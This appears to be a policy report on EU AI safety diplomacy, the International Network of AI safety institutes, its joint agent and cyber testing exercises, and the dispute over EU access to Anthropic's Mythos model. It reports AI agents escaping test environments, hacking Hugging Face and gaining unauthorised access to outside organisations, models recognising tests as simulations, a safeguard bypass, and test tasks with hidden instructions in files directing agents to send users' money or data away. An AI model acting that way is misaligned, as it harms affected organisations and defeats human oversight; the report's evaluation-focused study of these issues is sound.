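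This is a sensible proposal for a forum of that size. Governments that disagree about regulation may still accept the same account of what AI systems can do, and a UN panel has a better claim to speak to all of them than one appointed by a few rich countries. But if the capabilities of frontier AI change within weeks, as the EU's own description suggests, peer-reviewed and internationally validated evidence will often arrive late. The EU said that only such evidence provides a solid basis for policy, yet it had already regulated general-purpose models without waiting for it. The AI Act uses a computing threshold as a rough proxy for danger because lawmakers had no agreed way to measure danger directly.

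The EU's one practical point on frontier AI was that recent developments had shown "the importance of timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness". It did not identify the developments or propose who should share what information, with whom, and how quickly.

The EU closed by admitting that "we do not know everything," and said this was why evidence and cooperation between governments were necessary. It offered to learn from others as well as share its own experience.

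### What the EU asked for and what it left out

Other governments could agree to nearly everything in the statement without changing their laws. The EU asked them to:

- protect the panel's independence;
- act decisively to keep children safe;
- give companies, researchers and civil society a real part in the discussions;
- keep working together "in structured and transparent ways".

The EU described its own rules as an example of regulation that intervenes only where risks are too high, but did not ask anyone to copy them. It also did not propose common tests for advanced models or a deadline for the dialogue to produce results.

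The EU's largest omission was the loss of human control over AI, which governments had raised at Bletchley and described in more detail in Seoul, with the EU's agreement both times. The EU also mentioned biotechnology only as a source of benefits, although it had joined the Bletchley warning about biological risks. It proposed no limits on development, such as a level of capability at which a company would have to stop. The phrase "at any cost" implies that some costs are too high, but the EU did not say which.

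The need for agreement among 27 governments probably explains part of this, as does the audience. Many UN members care more about access to AI than about the behaviour of models they do not build, and a first meeting was a poor place to demand limits. It is harder to explain why the EU did not mention its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which were less than four weeks from taking effect and were the most concrete experience it had to offer.

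### The autumn of 2026

Von der Leyen soon went further than the Geneva statement in her annual address to the European Parliament on 16 September. She said she would invite the main frontier companies to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). "Pacing" means deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced systems so that safety work can keep up. She offered to support the companies' efforts rather than order them to slow down. She also called for countries to work together on testing frontier models.

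Five days later she signed the Finnish President's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), along with leaders or ministers from 20 countries. They warned that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They wanted mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed certain capability thresholds.

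The call fills most of the gaps in the Geneva statement, but it has a different status because it is not an agreed position of the EU and its 27 members. Von der Leyen signed as Commission President, and the leaders of only eight member states signed with her. France did not sign, nor did the US, China, the UK, Japan or India, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

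France produced its own text on 9 November, when Macron hosted leaders, companies and researchers for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publishing non-sensitive test findings, and sharing warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

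The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), names six governments. Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK had joined them by the next day, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The EU is on neither list, although France, Finland and the Netherlands signed as individual states. The declaration remained open to new signatures.

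The EU's absence makes little legal difference, because EU law already requires companies that sell the most capable models in Europe to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The call is also weaker than EU law in important ways. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and the signatories set no common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety organisation CeSIA complained that the call lacked teeth. Still, if the EU had signed, it would have been the only signatory with powers to enforce much of the call across 27 countries.

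At a summit in Dublin that week, EU leaders discussed both the dangers of AI and how to strengthen Europe's AI industry, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026).

On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The closest thing to an EU position on such a framework is the September call, which had no deadline. In it, von der Leyen supported building on existing UN mechanisms and exploring a new institution, though exploring an institution is much less than agreeing on one.

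British Prime Minister Andy Burnham had been planning since September to seek a global AI agreement through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he named it the Manchester Compact and proposed that it cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The EU does not appear to have replied by early December. It is a member of the G20 in its own right, so it will have a seat in the negotiations if Britain can start them.

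## The AI Office and other countries' safety institutes, from 2024

When Viola told Euronews in September 2024 that he wanted a coalition built on contacts between AI safety offices, he had already helped to start one such contact. On 11 July 2024 he and Laurie Locascio, the head of NIST, opened a technical dialogue in Washington between the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue*, it had three topics:

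- marking AI-generated content with watermarks and similar methods;
- government computing infrastructure;
- AI for societal good, which in practice meant weather modelling to anticipate environmental disasters.

Very little of this concerned dangerous capabilities. The directors of the two bodies, Lucilla Sioli for the EU and Elizabeth Kelly for the US, discussed "key risks", but the follow-up work they described was about watermarking and the risks of synthetic content. Neither side announced any test of whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Many of the experts came from science and weather agencies. Weather was one of the five fields in the arrangement Viola signed with the State Department in 2023, so the dialogue partly continued that work.

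In his own statement, Viola said that EU-US cooperation "paves the way for an international network among key partners". Governments had set out that ambition in Seoul two months earlier, and the network met for the first time that November.

### Singapore and the UK

Also in 2024, the Commission's services signed an administrative arrangement with Singapore's digital ministry to begin cooperation between the AI Office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The arrangement covers far more of a safety institute's core work than the Washington agenda did. According to EU Reporter's *EU and Singapore strengthen co-operation on AI safety*, the two sides agreed to test and evaluate general-purpose models together, develop tools and benchmarks, exchange information on safety, and cooperate on standards and research. Vestager made the political statement for the Commission. The publicly known joint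 testing took place in the wider international network, where Singapore had a leading role.

No comparable agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute appears to exist. *EU-UK digital cooperation* (Niestadt, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, described the two bodies as working together on AI safety and security. However, the only administrative arrangement it listed was one on online platforms, which DG CONNECT signed with Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in May 2024. That arrangement suggests that Brexit does not prevent the two sides from signing a similar one on AI.

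In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the mandates of the AI Office and the UK institute overlap, and sorted their possible relations into collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. Some separation may be justified because companies voluntarily let the UK institute test their models, and they might hesitate if its findings went straight to an EU enforcer.

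### The International Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. France takes part both as a member and through the EU.

The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, where they discussed synthetic content, joint testing and risk assessment. The AI Office's clearest influence on the Network's work was in risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024), the Office had done much of the preparation on this topic and coordinated with the UK a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI. The statement called for transparent, reproducible and comprehensive assessments that lead to action, involve many kinds of stakeholders and are repeated as models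 change.

The group met again in Paris in February 2025 and in Vancouver in July. In December its members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The Network's new name dropped the word "safety". In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US centre CAISI, successor to the AI Safety Institute, promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and to promote practices that reflect American values. The technical work changed less than the language, since the members had focused from the start on how to measure AI systems.

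In February 2026 they published a list of points they agreed on: evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before running it, describe their methods so that others can repeat it, and estimate the uncertainty in their results. They had not settled how much to publish when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

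The Network finished its first best-practice guide around its meeting in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for third-party evaluators, covering how to:

- define objectives and choose benchmarks;
- make results from different evaluators comparable;
- draw out a model's full capabilities (a weak prompt can make a capable model look harmless);
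- keep logs and find errors.

Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on one of the questions left open in February. The members planned to work on agents next.

### The joint testing exercises

The Network has published three joint testing exercises, in which several members test the same models and compare their methods. The US, the UK and Singapore led the first, a pilot for the San Francisco meeting. Its report does not document the other members' roles. The second exercise, for Paris, covered several languages and cybersecurity. Singapore ran all the language tests on its own platform, wrote the guide for the people scoring the answers and led the analysis.

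The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. Nine members took part, all except the US. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) states that the exercise was mainly meant to learn how to test agents, rather than to rank models. The paper does not name the models.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two models, A and B, 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a third party. In a third kind, the agent could easily leak information by accident, for example when posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.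 The tools were simulated so that a failure could not hurt anyone.

Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average and model B about 23%. An agent failed if it caused harm, but also if it refused a harmless task or, in some cases, was unable to complete one. Such breakdowns occurred in about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

Two more models, C and D, acted as judges, and human annotators checked their verdicts. Depending on the language, model C's verdicts differed from the humans' on 15% to 36% of the tasks, and model D's on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. In one case they rated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Some agents also identified the test as a simulation, which weakens the evidence about how they would behave in real use.

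The UK led the second strand, on cybersecurity, and ran the tests with Australia and the AI Office. They gave two open-source models, E and F, hacking puzzles from two public collections, one of 40 professional-level tasks and one of 79 generally easier ones. The testers then changed one setting at a time, such as the wording of the prompt, the available tools, the randomness of the output or the amount of text the model could process.

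Most of these changes made little difference. The choice of puzzle collection mattered most, and more randomness made model E worse. Model E ran out of its text allowance on about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder puzzles, but doubling the allowance hardly helped, so the limit had not caused the failures. The most useful lesson was that each puzzle should be run several times. On the easier collection, each model solved roughly half the puzzles on some attempts but not others, so two institutes that ran each puzzle once could easily report different results for the same model. Five attempts removed most of the avoidable uncertainty, and ten were not much better.

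The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) described the AI Office as contributing "deep technical expertise". Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) gave a less favourable account in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which coded the documented role of every institute in all three exercises. They found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented run of a model in any exercise, though Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third. The study used the AI Office as its example of "execution without design", meaning that it ran tests others had designed.

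That label is a little harsh, because the three institutes in the cybersecurity strand each varied different settings. The coding also relies on published reports, which may leave out some of the work. But the label does reflect a real limit, because although the AI Office had shown that it could run a shared set of cyber tests on models anyone can download, it had not publicly shown that it could design such tests or handle a secret model securely.

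### The dispute over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company judged it too dangerous for general release and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first.

The UK institute was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026). It published its findings within six days. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network. Two days later, the British government wrote to business leaders about the threat.

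The AI Office was already in contact with Anthropic, which had signed the EU code of practice, but on 6 May Sioli told a committee of the European Parliament that the talks had not produced access to Mythos. Anthropic had declined to attend a hearing, citing short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. In May, thirty members of the Parliament wrote to Virkkunen to demand access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

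Viola met Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on 28 February 2024, more than two years before the talks on Mythos, according to a Politico report that Vranken cites in *Meeting Director-General Vioala and Anthropic*. Vranken asked DG CONNECT for documents about the meeting, and its answer is still listed as overdue. It is not publicly known whether Viola took part in the Mythos talks.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told the Commission around the end of May that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems.

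On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5, the new version, or to Fable 5, a more restricted model. Kahn (2026) reported that the ban applied even to foreigners inside the US, and that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

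The department lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide, but at first Anthropic could release Mythos 5 only to approved US organisations.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, ENISA had access for defensive use only and, like the UK institute, had not received version 5.1. By contrast, ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for structured access to advanced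 models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. There is no public sign that the AI Office itself has tested Mythos.

### Why the EU had to wait

Anthropic has not publicly explained its choice. In CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, attributed it partly to the UK having an institute for testing models, with secure procedures and a 2024 agreement with the US on shared methods and staff exchanges, while the EU had legal authority but no equivalent body. She also wrote that the US government trusted its European allies less than before, and that a company that brought Mythos to the EU market would expose itself to the AI Act.

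Fear of the AI Act is a plausible explanation for Anthropic's decision about who got access to Mythos, but it cannot be the main one. Anthropic also did not give the model to the institutes of Japan, Canada, Australia or Singapore, none of which enforces that law, and OpenAI was willing to deal with the Commission directly. The EU's role as a regulator may still have affected which of its bodies got access, since Anthropic chose a cybersecurity agency over the office that enforces the Act.

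The UK's technical record explains more. Anthropic had a reason to involve its institute, which could produce a useful public evaluation in less than a week. The institute also had more than 150 staff in early 2025, according to Voss, a German member of the European Parliament. He counted about 85 in the AI Office, only about 30 of whom worked specifically on the AI Act. The AI Office has since grown to more than 125, but it reportedly began enforcement in August 2026 with a team of 36.

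Headcount may matter less than the terms of employment. Farrell noted that the UK institute could pay technical experts double the normal civil service salary, while the AI Office hired its technology specialists on yearly contracts for at most six years. The AI Office still had no lead scientific adviser in April 2026, although applications had opened in late 2024. Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, also blamed hiring that takes months and tries to balance nationalities. Better pay and faster hiring would be worthwhile whatever the reason for Anthropic's decision.

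On the available evidence, US policy does not explain the EU's exclusion in April and May, because the export order came later. It does help explain the delay over the summer. It also limits what an institute can gain from a good technical record. The UK institute, for example, did not receive version 5.1. The think tank CEPS (2026) wanted the AI Office to be able to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities itself, but noted that the US had shown it could cut off access overnight without Europe having a say.

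The Network's published work covers how to test a model once an institute has access to it. The Network gives no member a right to another's access, so it did not solve the problem for its members. The EU could read the UK's published findings, as anyone could.

The Commission answered that the law would secure access. In May its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. When the Commission got access in September, he credited "constructive" engagement with Anthropic. The new powers may have given the Commission more leverage, but Anthropic had made its offer two months before they took effect, and there is no evidence that the Commission used them to get access.

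In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had used its powers to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests concerned incidents in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient and, unlike a voluntary institute, could compel an answer.

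*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. On models like Mythos, Ilves argued that a company may stay outside the Act by keeping a model in a closed preview, but Farrell argued that the Act applies from the earliest stage of training if the company plans to sell the model in the EU. Even if Farrell is right, the US could reimpose its export order, and Anthropic might then face an EU demand for access and a US ban on granting it. The Commission has not yet had to deal with such a conflict.
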